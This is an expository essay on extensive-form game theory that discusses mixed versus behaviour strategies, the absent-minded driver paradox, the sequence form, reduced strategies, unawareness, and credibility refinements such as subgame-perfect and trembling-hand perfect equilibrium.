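Von Neumann and Morgenstern had a familiar example of forgetful players in bridge, which they treated as a game between two players, each acting through two partners who see different cards. When a player bids for one partner, it has "forgotten" the other's hand.

A simpler game shows why separate lotteries can be worse for a partnership. Two partners in different rooms each put down a coin, and an opponent in a third room calls heads or tails. The opponent pays the partners 1 if their coins match and the call was wrong, and nothing otherwise. Before they separate, the partners can toss a coin to decide whether both will play heads or both tails. They then win half the time, whatever the opponent calls.

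If each of them tosses a separate coin instead, they win only a quarter of the time, and no other pair of separate lotteries guarantees more. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities with which the partners play heads. They win with probability *pq* if the opponent calls tails and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if the opponent calls heads. The product of these two winning probabilities is at most 1/16, because *p*(1 − *p*) and *q*(1 − *q*) are each at most 1/4. So at least one of the two winning probabilities is 1/4 or less. The lecture slides *Games in Extensive Form* give a simpler example, in which one person chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and chooses again. That person can draw "left, left" or "right, right" with equal probability, but no behaviour strategy has the same effect.

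The partners' game has no Nash equilibrium if they may use only behaviour strategies. Whatever lottery the opponent uses, the partners do best by both playing the same side with certainty, and the opponent then does best by calling that side. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Kuhn and the mathematician John Isbell with showing that equilibria can disappear under this restriction.

A mixed strategy helps the partners because a partner whose slip has "heads, heads" on it knows what the other did. In bridge, by contrast, partners who have agreed on a bidding system still don't know each other's cards. The dissertation *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* (1994) identifies a condition weaker than perfect recall, called A-loss, that determines when mixed strategies can make up for everything a player forgets.

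### The absent-minded driver

A behaviour strategy can also lack an equivalent mixed strategy. This happens only if a player can pass through the same information set twice in one play, which Kuhn's definition of a game did not allow. A pure strategy gives the same action both times, so a player who draws a plan in advance can go left twice or right twice, but never left and then right. A player who tosses a coin each time can also go left and then right.

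Piccione and Rubinstein call this condition *absentmindedness* and illustrate it with a man in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit on the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he comes to one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

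He has two pure strategies. "Exit" earns 0 and "continue" earns 1, so no lottery between them can average more than 1. But suppose he continues with probability *p* at each exit, drawing afresh each time. He gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so his average payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is largest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Isbell showed in 1957 that a lone decision-maker can gain from a behaviour strategy in this way only if they are absentminded.

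The trouble starts when the driver comes to an exit and thinks again. If he made the trip many times with *p* = 2/3, he would see the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. He now asks which *p* would be best from here on. At the first exit, *p* is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², and at the second it is worth 4 − 3*p*, so he maximizes

3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*).

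The answer is *p* = 1/3, so he wants to abandon his plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he knew all along that he would come to an exit. If he revised the plan like this at every exit, he would average only 1, the same as if he never exited. His belief of 3/5 would also be wrong, because it assumed that he had continued with probability 2/3 at the first exit.

The only value of *p* he would keep after this kind of reconsideration is 4/9, which means exiting with probability 5/9. His expected payoff is then 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than the 4/3 he would get by keeping to the original plan.

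Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the example involves "no paradox or inconsistency". They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, so he should take it as given that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he leaves now, he gets 4 with probability 2/5, which averages 8/5. If he continues, he expects 2 if he is at the first exit (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) and 1 if he is at the second, which also averages 8/5 (3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1). Since both actions are equally good, he has no reason to depart from the plan. In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, they repeat that the decision that is optimal at the start remains optimal on the road.

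In their response to the critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein ask why a driver should treat a change of mind at one exit as a single event, when the same argument should persuade him again in identical circumstances at the next. They count several other replies that also defend exiting with probability 1/3, each from different assumptions. The economist Itzhak Gilboa, for example, treats the driver as two independent agents, either of whom may come first. That game has another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, which the real driver can't achieve because he can't tell which agent he is.

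The calculation by Aumann and colleagues also depends on how the driver forms his belief. The figure of 3/5 comes from counting visits to exits. He could instead count trips, dividing the probability of each trip equally among the exits he sees on it. This gives 2/3 for the first exit. Continuing is then worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3, so he would no longer follow the plan to randomize. Piccione and Rubinstein do not insist on either method, but they show that a driver who counts trips will accept losing bets. Suppose he always continues, and his road is equally likely to have one exit or two. Counting trips, he believes at each exit that he is on the short road with probability 1/2. He therefore accepts a bet that pays him $1.10 on the short road and costs him $1 on the long one. But on the long road he is offered the bet twice and loses $2, so he loses money on average.

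Both sides agree that the driver should plan in the bar to exit with probability 1/3. They disagree about what he can change once he is on the road, which the game tree does not specify. The reply by Aumann and colleagues seems better if he has no control over what he does at the other exit, but that is an extra assumption. It is unnecessary with perfect recall, because an optimal plan remains optimal at every information set that the player reaches while following it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's claim that a player loses nothing by planning ahead still holds for the driver, but he can do worse if he reconsiders his plan on the road.

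### Infinite games and unforeseen actions

Kuhn worked with finite game trees, while a game repeated without end has infinitely many histories. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, there are 4 possible histories after one round, 16 after two and 4ᵗ after *t*. A plan must specify a move for each history. No numbered list, even an infinite one, could contain all such plans, so no lottery can give every plan a positive probability.

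The difficulty is greater when an action can be any number in an interval, such as a price. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, give the example of a person who offers another a share between 0 and 1. The second person's plan must divide all possible offers into those to accept and those to reject. Some divisions are so irregular that the probability of accepting a random offer is undefined, and so are the average payoffs.

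In *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games* (1964), Aumann has a player make one random draw before the game, and every later action depends on that draw and on what the player has observed. This avoids putting a probability distribution directly on the set of all plans, and it extends Kuhn's equivalence to infinite games with perfect recall. Theorists can therefore describe a randomized strategy in a repeated game, including a randomized punishment, by giving a lottery for each history. They can't assume this works for players with bounded memory, who may forget what they did. Heymann and colleagues prove both directions of Kuhn's theorem for continuous actions without using a game tree. They start from what each decision-maker knows and don't need to specify the order of play.

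Games in which players are unaware of some of their options need a different extension. Ann can't draw lots over plans containing an action she has never thought of, and she may discover new actions during play. Foo and Schipper show that perfect recall still gives each mixed strategy an equivalent behaviour strategy, as long as players do not invent false pasts to explain how they got where they are. The converse fails unless a player's awareness stays the same along each path of play.

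### The sequence form

Behaviour strategies are short to write down but hard to optimize. To find the probability of a particular ending, we multiply the probabilities of the player's choices at every decision on the way, so the average payoff contains products of the numbers we are trying to choose. Mixed strategies avoid these products, but they need a probability for each plan, and there are too many plans to list.

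The *sequence form* avoids both problems by using the products themselves as variables. For every action at every information set, it has one number: the probability that the player makes that choice and all of his or her own earlier choices on the way to it, leaving out chance and the other players. Ann's mixed strategy in the table above gives her four such numbers:

| Ann's sequence | Value |
|---|---|
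| take | 0.4 |
| leave | 0.6 |
| leave, take | 0.2 |
| leave, leave | 0.4 |

The first two must add up to 1, and the last two must add up to the value of "leave". Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations correspond to a behaviour strategy, which we recover by division: 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3. If *x* stands for Ann's numbers and *y* for Bob's, her average payoff is

*x*(take) + 3 × *x*(leave, take) × *y*(leave) + 4 × *x*(leave, leave) × *y*(leave, leave).

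No term contains two of Ann's variables, so her payoff is linear in *x* once Bob's strategy is fixed. In a two-player game of pure conflict, a computer can therefore find optimal strategies by linear programming, a method for optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. Apart from one constant for the start, there are never more variables than branches in the tree. Perfect recall is again essential, because exactly one sequence of the player's own choices must lead to each information set.

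In *Foundations of extensive-form games*, Farina (2024) traces the method to a 1962 paper by I. Romanovskii and to 1996 work by Bernhard von Stengel, partly with Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo. He teaches it with Kuhn's three-card poker game from 1950. The first player has six information sets with two actions at each, so there are 64 complete plans but only 12 sequences. Farina adds that at least one learning procedure can run exactly on the huge table of complete plans without listing them, so researchers were wrong to think the table always rules out efficient computation.

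In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, Yorulmaz and Başar (2026) use the sequence form to study a mediator, such as an online platform, that wants to influence players without knowing their payoffs. The mediator can recommend actions and pay the players, but after each play it sees only the result and the information sets reached. Their algorithm learns enough about the payoffs to steer the players, who are also learning, towards the equilibrium the mediator likes best, while the average payment shrinks towards zero. They assume perfect recall and test the method on Kuhn's three-card poker.

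## Why a strategy covers situations that it rules out itself

In the game with four dollars, Ann takes the first dollar under both "take, take" and "take, leave". This ends the game, so she never reaches the three-dollar decision that the second entry covers. The definition of a strategy requires that entry anyway, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's arguments for complete plans don't explain why. A computer can even solve the game without the entry by using the sequence form, which has no variable for what Ann would do at the three-dollar decision after taking the first dollar.

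### Reduced strategies

A strategy *allows* a situation if chance and the other players could act so that play reaches it. Otherwise it *prevents* the situation. "Take, take" allows the one-dollar decision and prevents the three-dollar one. A *reduced strategy* is a strategy without its instructions for the situations it prevents, so "take, take" and "take, leave" both become "take".

Deleting a strategy's instructions for situations it rules out never affects play. Two strategies lead to the same play against everything the others might do exactly when they differ only in situations that both prevent. To prove this, suppose first that two strategies lead to different plays while chance and the other players follow the same plans. Both strategies allow the point where the plays separate, and everyone else acts alike there, so the two strategies must give different instructions at that point.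 Now suppose instead that they give different instructions in a situation that at least one of them allows. They first disagree either in that situation or at an earlier decision on the way to it. Both strategies allow the decision where they first disagree, so chance and the other players can bring play to it, and from there the plays separate.

Bob's strategies shrink in the same way as Ann's, because taking two dollars prevents his decision about four. Each player now has three reduced strategies instead of four full ones:

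| Ann's plan | Bob: take | Bob: leave, take | Bob: leave, leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| leave, take | 0, 2 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| leave, leave | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 |

The reduced table has one equilibrium, in the top left cell, where the full table had four. The reduction is much larger in the version with 100 dollars, where each player has only 51 reduced strategies: take at the first opportunity, at the second, and so on up to the fiftieth, or never take. In matching pennies with an open coin, however, the second player keeps all four strategies, because the first player decides which entry applies.

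Players can also reason about each other using only the reduced table. A strategy is *weakly dominated* if another one never gives the player less and sometimes gives more. Bob's "leave, leave" is weakly dominated, since he gains nothing by refusing four dollars. Once we cross it out, Ann has no reason to leave three dollars, so we cross out her "leave, leave" too. Bob's "leave, take" is then worse than taking two dollars, and once we cross that out, Ann should take the first dollar.

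In *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, Bicchieri and Schulte (1996) proved that this kind of reasoning gives the same answer in the tree as in the table for every finite game with perfect recall. In the tree, they judge each strategy only at the information sets that can be reached if the player follows it. So players don't need instructions for situations their own strategies rule out, either to carry out their plans or to work out in this way what the others will do.

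### Rubinstein's critique

The economist Rubinstein (1991) argued in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that game theorists usually explain a strategy as a plan of action but use the word differently. In ordinary language, a plan has to deal with events outside the planner's control, but not with situations that the plan avoids. Someone who plans to drive to work should know what to do if the road is closed, but doesn't need to choose a seat on the train. An ordinary plan is therefore a reduced strategy, and a full strategy must describe more than a plan of action.

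Rubinstein proposes that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal. In the four-dollar game, taking one dollar is optimal for Ann only if Bob would take two. Whether he would depends on what he expects her to do with three. If he expects her to take the three, he takes the two, because he would get nothing by leaving them. If he expects her to leave the three, he would rather wait and take four, and Ann could then do better by leaving the one dollar and taking three.

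Bob therefore needs a belief about what Ann would do with three dollars, and a plan that consists only of "take" does not supply one. On this view, the second entry in Ann's strategy represents Bob's belief. That belief matters even if Bob never has to act on it, because it is part of Ann's reason for taking the first dollar. Bonanno suggests a similar reading more tentatively. He writes that if a player knowingly ends the game at once, it isn't clear what it would mean for that player to "choose" a later action as well. Perhaps, then, a strategy combines a description of one player's behaviour with a conjecture in the other player's mind.

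On this reading, Ann does not fully choose her strategy, because she does not choose what Bob believes. Games with more than two players also require the other players to share the same beliefs. If Carol is playing too, she and Bob must agree about what Ann would do at the three-dollar decision, because Ann's strategy has only one entry for it. They must agree even though Ann plans never to reach that decision and they may have no experience to learn from. Restricting the strategies players may use also restricts their beliefs. A theorist who allows only simple strategies, for example, assumes that everyone expects simple behaviour even from a player who has abandoned a plan.

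Rubinstein's reading fits equilibrium theory well, but it fits the minimax theorem less well. When Ann picks a row in a game of pure conflict to guarantee herself a certain payoff, she doesn't need to know what Bob believes, and a reduced strategy guarantees her the same payoff as a complete one. The formal definition works for both uses, which may be why people still explain it as a plan.

### Slips and working backwards

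In the game as we described it, a player who decides to take the dollar always gets it, so the extra instructions can't be explained as protection against her own mistakes. If Ann could accidentally knock the first dollar back onto the table and then face three dollars, the tree should include that slip as a chance event. Her plan would then no longer rule out the three-dollar decision, and the instruction would be an ordinary precaution against chance, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's first argument covers. Selten later used small probabilities of error to test whether planned responses are credible, but that is a different purpose from explaining what a plan is.

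Another answer is that a careful player produces the extra instructions anyway, because she has to work backwards from the end of the game. Suppose Ann can stay at home with a book, which gives her and Bob 2 each. If she goes out instead, Bob learns of it, and they each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert without seeing the other's choice. They want to meet, but Ann prefers Bach and Bob prefers Stravinsky:

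| If Ann goes out | Bob: Bach | Bob: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Let *q* be the probability, in Ann's opinion, that Bob would choose Bach if she went out. Bach is then worth 3*q* to her and Stravinsky 1 − *q*. The two are equal when *q* = 1/4, so she would choose Bach above that value and Stravinsky below it. Going out is worth the larger of the two numbers, and she compares it with the 2 she gets at home. Stravinsky can never be worth more than 1, while Bach is worth more than 2 if *q* is above 2/3. Ignoring ties, her calculation gives a complete strategy for every *q*:

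| Ann's value of *q* | First decision | Second decision, if she went out |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/4 | stay at home | Stravinsky |
| between 1/4 and 2/3 | stay at home | Bach |
| above 2/3 | go out | Bach |

If *q* is 1/2, for example, Bach is worth 1.5 to Ann and Stravinsky 0.5. She would choose Bach if she went out, so going out is worth 1.5, and she stays at home because that is worth more. To decide this, she first had to work out which concert she would attend.

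She could also have worked forwards. She has only three reduced strategies: stay at home, go out to Bach, or go out to Stravinsky. If *q* is 1/2, these are worth 2, 1.5 and 0.5. She can pick the first without comparing the other two. Working backwards is often easier in a long game, and it explains where the extra instructions might come from, but a player who wants only the best course of action doesn't have to do it.

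Michael Bratman argues that human plans are usually incomplete, because people don't have the time or mental capacity to settle every detail in advance. We form a general intention, such as getting a doctorate, and choose the topic and supervisor later. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, replies that this difference between plans and strategies disappears for the ideal agents of game theory, who can compute and remember anything without effort. Such an agent loses nothing by storing "superfluous instructions", though a plan without them would guide its actions just as well. This shows that the extra instructions do an ideal agent no harm, but not that the agent has any use for them. Roy thinks incomplete plans matter for people with limited abilities, because an intention narrows down the options they still have to consider.

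### Plans as beliefs about oneself

We can also read a strategy as a list of answers to hypothetical questions. "If there were three dollars on the table, Ann would take them" could be true even if she never thought about it, just as a glass in a cupboard would break if somebody dropped it. On this reading, a strategy describes what the player would do, and her plan describes what she thinks she would do. The two can differ, since Ann might sincerely plan to leave three dollars for Bob and then take them when she saw them.

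Battigalli, Di Tillio and Samet (2012), in *Strategies and interactive beliefs in dynamic games*, argue that a plan can only be a set of beliefs about one's own behaviour. If a player, Ann, could program a machine to carry out her strategy, as in the usual story about the normal form, programming it would be one of her actions, and the game tree should show it. Without a machine, she can only expect that she will do certain things when the time comes. An instruction for a situation that she plans to avoid is then her belief about what she would do if she reached it.

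Rational behaviour can be divided into two parts, *rational planning* and *material consistency*. Rational planning concerns only the player's beliefs. At every decision, including those she expects never to face, she believes she would choose an action that is best given her beliefs about the others and about her own later choices. She is materially consistent if, on the actual path of play, she never takes an action that she was certain she would not take there. If Ann plans to take the first dollar and then leaves it, her planning may be rational, but she is not materially consistent.

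Battigalli and colleagues show that this change of interpretation can alter what rational players do. Ann and Bob each run a firm, and each can produce a high or a low quantity. Ann goes first, and Bob sees her choice. Their profits are as follows:

| | Bob: low | Bob: high |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: high | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: low | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |

Bob's best reply to a high quantity is a low one, and his best reply to a low quantity is a high one. If we treat his strategy as a fact about him, then Ann, who is certain that he is rational, is also certain that he would respond to a high quantity with a low one. She therefore produces a high quantity and gets 3.

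Now suppose that the only facts are what actually happens and what the players believe. Ann could be certain that she will produce a low quantity and that Bob will behave rationally. Her certainty about Bob applies only to the case she expects, in which her quantity is low, so it leaves open what she would believe about him if she produced a high quantity. She may think that he would then produce a high quantity too, leaving her with 0. Given that belief, her low quantity is the better choice, because it earns her 1. Her beliefs are consistent, and both players act rationally.

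We get the usual answer back only if we assume that Ann would keep believing in Bob's rationality whichever quantity she chose. This seems reasonable in a game with two moves, but it is an additional assumption, and it is easy to miss when the model treats strategies as facts. In longer games, players who are all rational in this sense, and who commonly believe it at the start, may not even follow the path of a Nash equilibrium. Battigalli and colleagues think the assumptions are easier to see in a language that separates behaviour from beliefs, though they do not call the usual approach mistaken.

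### How to read an unexpected move

Separating plans from behaviour also lets us describe accidents. If players necessarily do what they plan, anyone who sees a surprising move must conclude that the player had a different plan. *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games* (Battigalli and De Vito, 2021) therefore describes what each player would do in every situation separately from what that player plans to do. An observer can then explain a surprising move as either a departure from the expected plan or a sign of a different one.

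The choice between these explanations matters in the concert game. Suppose Bob expects Ann to stay at home and thinks that she would choose Stravinsky if she went out. Then he hears that she has left the house. If he thinks she did so by mistake, he has no reason to change his mind about the rest of her plan, so he expects her at Stravinsky and goes there himself. If he thinks she meant to go out, he should conclude that she is heading for Bach, because she has given up a guaranteed payoff of 2 and Stravinsky can give her at most 1. Bob should then go to Bach as well. If Ann expects him to reason this way, she will go out on purpose and get 3.

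Game theorists call the second way of thinking *forward induction*, because the observer infers a player's future actions from her past ones. The first belongs to *backward induction*, which works back from the end of the game. Battigalli and De Vito make this connection exact by assuming "belief in continuation consistency", which means that each player always expects the others to follow their plans from now on, even if they have just failed to do so. In games where players move one at a time, see everything, and are never indifferent between two endings, this assumption leads to the backward-induction plans if all players also plan optimally and all of this is common belief in every situation. In some other games, the two ways of explaining surprises lead to entirely different sets of strategies.

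The disputed instruction now has a use that was missing from the earlier answers. If Bob treats Ann's departure from home as a mistake, he predicts her next action from the part of her plan that she never expected to need. A reduced strategy would show him only that she had meant to stay at home. If he treats the departure as deliberate, he discards that plan and looks for one that includes going out, so he needs only a list of reduced strategies. How much of a strategy matters therefore depends partly on how players explain each other's surprising actions, which the rules of the game do not specify.

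### Situations the player has never thought of

Every answer so far assumes that players can at least imagine the situations in question. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2009), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, study players who can't. Suppose Ann and Bob are both going out, and there is a Mozart concert in town as well. Ann knows about it, but it has never crossed Bob's mind. Before they choose, she can tell him about it or keep quiet. If she tells him, they play this game:

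| | Bob: Bach | Bob: Stravinsky | Bob: Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Ann: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann: Mozart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Mozart is Bob's best choice whatever Ann does, so she would choose it too and get a payoff of 2. If she says nothing, Bob sees only Bach and Stravinsky as options.

A theorist who knows the whole story can write down a strategy for Bob, such as "Mozart if Ann tells me, Stravinsky if she doesn't". With three actions in the first case and two in the second, he has six strategies. But before Ann speaks, Bob is unaware that there is anything to tell, so he can't adopt any of them as a plan. He can choose only between Bach and Stravinsky. As Heifetz and colleagues put it, a player does not necessarily "own" the full strategy at the beginning of the game.

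It would not be enough to remove Mozart from the tree whenever Bob can't go there, because what he can infer from Ann's behavior depends on why he can't go. Suppose instead that he knows about the concert, but it is in a distant town and he needs Ann's car. If she refuses to lend it, he can reason that she has given up a payoff of 2 from Mozart and must be hoping for 3 from Bach, so he goes to Bach. When he has never heard of the concert, he has the same two concerts left, Bach and Stravinsky, but he can infer nothing from Ann's silence and could reasonably go to either.

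Never having thought of a possibility also differs from giving it probability zero. Heifetz and colleagues describe a decision-maker who must choose policy 0 or policy 1 on an expert's advice. Policy 0 suits state 0 of the world, and policy 1 suits state 1. Both people lose 1 if the policy doesn't suit the state, and the expert loses another 10 by giving false advice. The decision-maker has thought only of state 0, but the expert recommends policy 1. The decision-maker can only conclude that the expert has lied for no good reason, and chooses policy 0. Someone who had thought of state 1 but given it probability zero would have a better explanation, that the state is 1 after all, and would follow the advice.

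Foo and Schipper describe a strategy in such a game as a list of answers to questions about what a player would do if they considered certain situations possible. The player need not have thought of the questions. In *Conditional dominance in games with unawareness* (2023), the theorist supplies the answers as part of describing the situation. The answers still matter to the players, because others can have beliefs about them. When Ann decides whether to mention Mozart, she needs to predict what Bob would do in each case. If she expects him to choose Bach with probability *q* when she says nothing, silence is worth 3*q* or 1 − *q* to her, whichever is larger, so she should keep quiet only if *q* is above 2/3.

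Other players may grasp only part of a strategy. Foo and Schipper therefore define *partial* strategies, which cover the situations in one version of the game and in any simpler versions that matter within it. Bob's partial strategies before Ann speaks are "Bach" and "Stravinsky". His choice between them in the simpler game he has in mind also determines what he does in the real one. This resembles Rubinstein's reading of the extra instructions as other people's beliefs, but it applies to situations that the player may actually reach.

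In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo handle the problem by giving each player a separate strategy for every game that the player might take to be the true one. Bob has one strategy for the game with Mozart and another for the game without it. Their later paper, *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), calls these *local* strategies. In a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, each local strategy is a best response to what the others do in its game, if that game is the true one.

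Halpern and Rêgo prove that such an equilibrium always exists by joining all the perceived games into one large ordinary game. They treat the Bob who knows about Mozart and the Bob who doesn't as two players, show that the large game has a Nash equilibrium, and translate it back. The same result holds for players who suspect there are actions they haven't thought of. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) compares this with a chess program that can't search to the end of the game, so it stops at some position and estimates the value of that position.

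Heifetz and colleagues doubt that equilibrium is the right idea here. People can reach an equilibrium by learning from experience or by agreeing on it beforehand, but Bob has had no chance to do either for a concert he has only just heard of. They ask instead which strategies a player could justify with reasonable beliefs about the others. They also expect Bob to consider why Ann told him about Mozart when he predicts where she will go.

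## When a planned response is credible

In all four equilibria of the game with four dollars, Ann takes the first dollar. The equilibria differ only in instructions that the players never carry out. In other games, such instructions can determine the outcome.

### The entry game

A firm is thinking of opening a shop in a town that has only one. If it stays out, it gets 0 and the existing shop, the incumbent, gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and has two options. It can tolerate the newcomer, which gives them 1 each, or fight by starting a price war, which leaves the firm with −1 and the incumbent with 0. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell:

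| | Incumbent: tolerate | Incumbent: fight |
|---|---|---|
| Firm: stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Firm: enter | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |

"Enter" and "tolerate" form a Nash equilibrium. So do "stay out" and "fight", because the firm would lose 1 by entering and the incumbent can't get more than 2. But the second equilibrium depends on a threat that the incumbent would not carry out. If the firm did enter, the incumbent would get 1 by tolerating and 0 by fighting, so it would tolerate.

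The problem is the instruction "fight if the firm enters", which is off the path of play. To test for a Nash equilibrium, we ask whether the incumbent could gain by changing its strategy while the firm stays out. It couldn't, because it never uses the instruction. The firm, however, has to consider the instruction when it works out what entering would bring. *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality* (Cao and Dang, 2025) notes that Nash equilibrium does not restrict behaviour at information sets that players reach with probability zero. Even an uncertain threat can deter the firm. If the incumbent would fight with probability *f*, entering is worth 1 − 2*f* to the firm, so any *f* of at least 1/2 keeps it out.

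*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* describes empty threats as plans that are optimal today but suboptimal tomorrow. Von Neumann and Morgenstern argued that a plan must cover the response to a deviation, but their argument does not require that the player would want to carry out that response when the time came.

### Subgame perfection and trembling hands

Selten found a way to exclude such threats in a 1965 article on competition between a few large firms. A *subgame* is a part of the tree that starts at a single decision point and contains everything that can follow it, without splitting any information set. A profile is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium* if its instructions form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. In the entry game, the incumbent's decision is a one-player subgame whose only equilibrium is to tolerate. Of the four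 equilibria in the game with four dollars, only the one in which both players take at every opportunity is subgame perfect. In the other three, at least one player plans to leave three or four dollars on the table.

This test does not apply at decision points where no subgame begins. Suppose the firm can enter with a red sign or a blue one, and the incumbent must respond before it learns the colour. The colour affects nobody's payoff, but the incumbent now has two decision points in one information set. The only subgame is therefore the whole game, so "stay out" with "fight" counts as subgame perfect again.

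Selten dealt with this in 1975, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*. He renamed the concept he had earlier called "perfect" to "subgame perfect" and defined a stricter one. It supposes that the players' hands tremble, so that every action at each information set has some small minimum probability and every situation can arise. A strategy profile is *trembling-hand perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria of such games as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

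If the firm enters by mistake with probability *ε*, the incumbent averages 2(1 − *ε*) + *ε* by tolerating and 2(1 − *ε*) by fighting. Tolerating is better however small *ε* is, so the incumbent fights only by mistake, and the probability that it fights goes to zero as mistakes become rarer. The colour of the sign no longer affects this result. Subgame perfection requires unused instructions to be best responses to each other wherever a subgame begins, while trembling-hand perfection requires every unused instruction to be a best response to some pattern of rare mistakes that would bring it into use. Selten proved that every finite game with perfect recall has a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, and that all such equilibria are subgame perfect.

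In Selten's definition, a player trembles independently at each information set, as if a separate agent made each decision. She therefore has to allow for her own future mistakes, which can lead her to use a weakly dominated strategy. Suppose Ann can type in a code herself or ask Bob to do it, and both get 1 if the code is right and 0 if it is wrong. Planning to type it herself, correctly, guarantees 1, so this plan weakly dominates asking Bob. But if she is twice as likely as Bob to mistype, she should ask him, however rare the mistakes become. Asking Bob is therefore part of a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium of the tree. If we instead apply the trembles to whole strategies in the table, perfect equilibria never use weakly dominated strategies, as Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*. Quasi-perfect equilibrium, a variant, also avoids the problem by assuming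 that players do not anticipate their own trembles.

In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed *sequential equilibrium*, which pairs a strategy profile with a belief at each information set about how play got there. Every instruction must be optimal given those beliefs, and the beliefs must be ones that small trembles could produce. Pimienta and Shen's *On the Equivalence between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium* shows that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibrium coincide for almost all payoffs.

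All of these concepts leave some freedom in choosing beliefs about events that don't occur in equilibrium. Suppose the firm can enter with a small or a large investment, and the incumbent can't tell which it has made. A price war is worthwhile for the incumbent only if the investment is small. In a sequential equilibrium, the firm can then stay out because the incumbent would assume that any entry involved a small investment and start a price war. The incumbent never sees evidence against this belief, because the firm never enters.

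*Agnostic Sequential Rationality* rejects instructions that depend on a single arbitrary belief. In an *agnostic sequential equilibrium*, an unused instruction must be optimal under every belief that explains the surprise without unnecessary deviations from the players' strategies. Cheap entry and expensive entry are each a single deviation, so the incumbent must allow for both, and "fight" is not optimal in both cases. Some games have no equilibrium this strict, so the paper also defines a version that can leave actions unspecified. For example, if staying out is best for the firm whatever the incumbent would do, the solution can specify "stay out" and leave the incumbent's response blank. A strategy, by definition, would have to include an action there, but the theory gives no reason to prefer one to another.

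### Checking one decision at a time

The *one-deviation principle* makes subgame perfection easier to test. In a finite game where players observe all earlier actions, a profile is subgame perfect if and only if no player can gain, after any history, by changing one action there and following the original plan afterwards. This means there is no need to check plans that change several instructions together. The game with 100 dollars has too many plans for anyone to check them all.

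Suppose Ann and Bob both plan to take the money at every opportunity. A player who faces *k* dollars gets *k* by taking them and nothing by leaving them just this once, because the other player takes the money next. Bob also gets nothing if he leaves the last 100 dollars, since they go to Ann. These hundred comparisons are therefore enough to show that the profile is subgame perfect.

To see why the principle holds, suppose that no single change to a player's plan helps, and consider a new plan with several changes. Look at a decision where the new plan differs from the old one for the last time. The two plans agree about everything afterwards, so this is a single change, and we can restore the old instruction without lowering the player's payoff. We then do the same for the changes that are now last, and continue until we are back at the old plan. The payoff never fell along the way, so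 the new plan was no better. We also have to check histories that the players' plans never reach. If the firm plans to stay out and the incumbent plans to fight, the firm can't gain by changing its decision, but the incumbent would gain by changing its own if the firm entered.

This proof requires a last change to the plan, and in an infinite game there may not be one. Suppose a woman can press a button every day, and she gets 1 if she presses it every day forever and 0 otherwise. She plans never to press it. Pressing it on one day and then returning to the plan gains her nothing, but pressing it every day would give her 1.

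The textbook *Sequential Games* extends the principle to a large class of sufficiently regular infinite games. The principle holds, for example, if differences between plans in the distant future have a negligible effect on payoffs. Suppose each round's payoff lies between 0 and 1, and a player gives each round 0.9 times the weight of the round before. Everything after the first hundred rounds is then worth less than 0.0003 in total. If an endless series of changes to a plan were profitable, a long enough finite part of it would be too, and the finite proof would apply. Games repeated forever usually meet this condition, so theorists can use the principle to check whether punishments in them are credible.

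According to *Games with infinite past*, backward induction in a game without a beginning still produces a profile that is an equilibrium in every subgame, but there may be no course of play that fits it. If the man who has always existed doesn't care whether he rings his bell, his plan is optimal because no change could make him better off, but he still can't carry it out.

### Whether the table leaves anything out

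Suppose the firm and the incumbent instead make their decisions at the same time, in sealed letters. The table is the same as before, but the tree now has no smaller subgame, so "stay out" and "fight" are subgame perfect here, though not in the original game. We therefore can't tell from a table alone which equilibria are subgame perfect, and Selten concluded in 1975 that the normal form is inadequate for this purpose. On his view, the order of moves matters because an incumbent that has seen the firm enter compares a payoff of 1 with a payoff of 0 and no longer compares plans.

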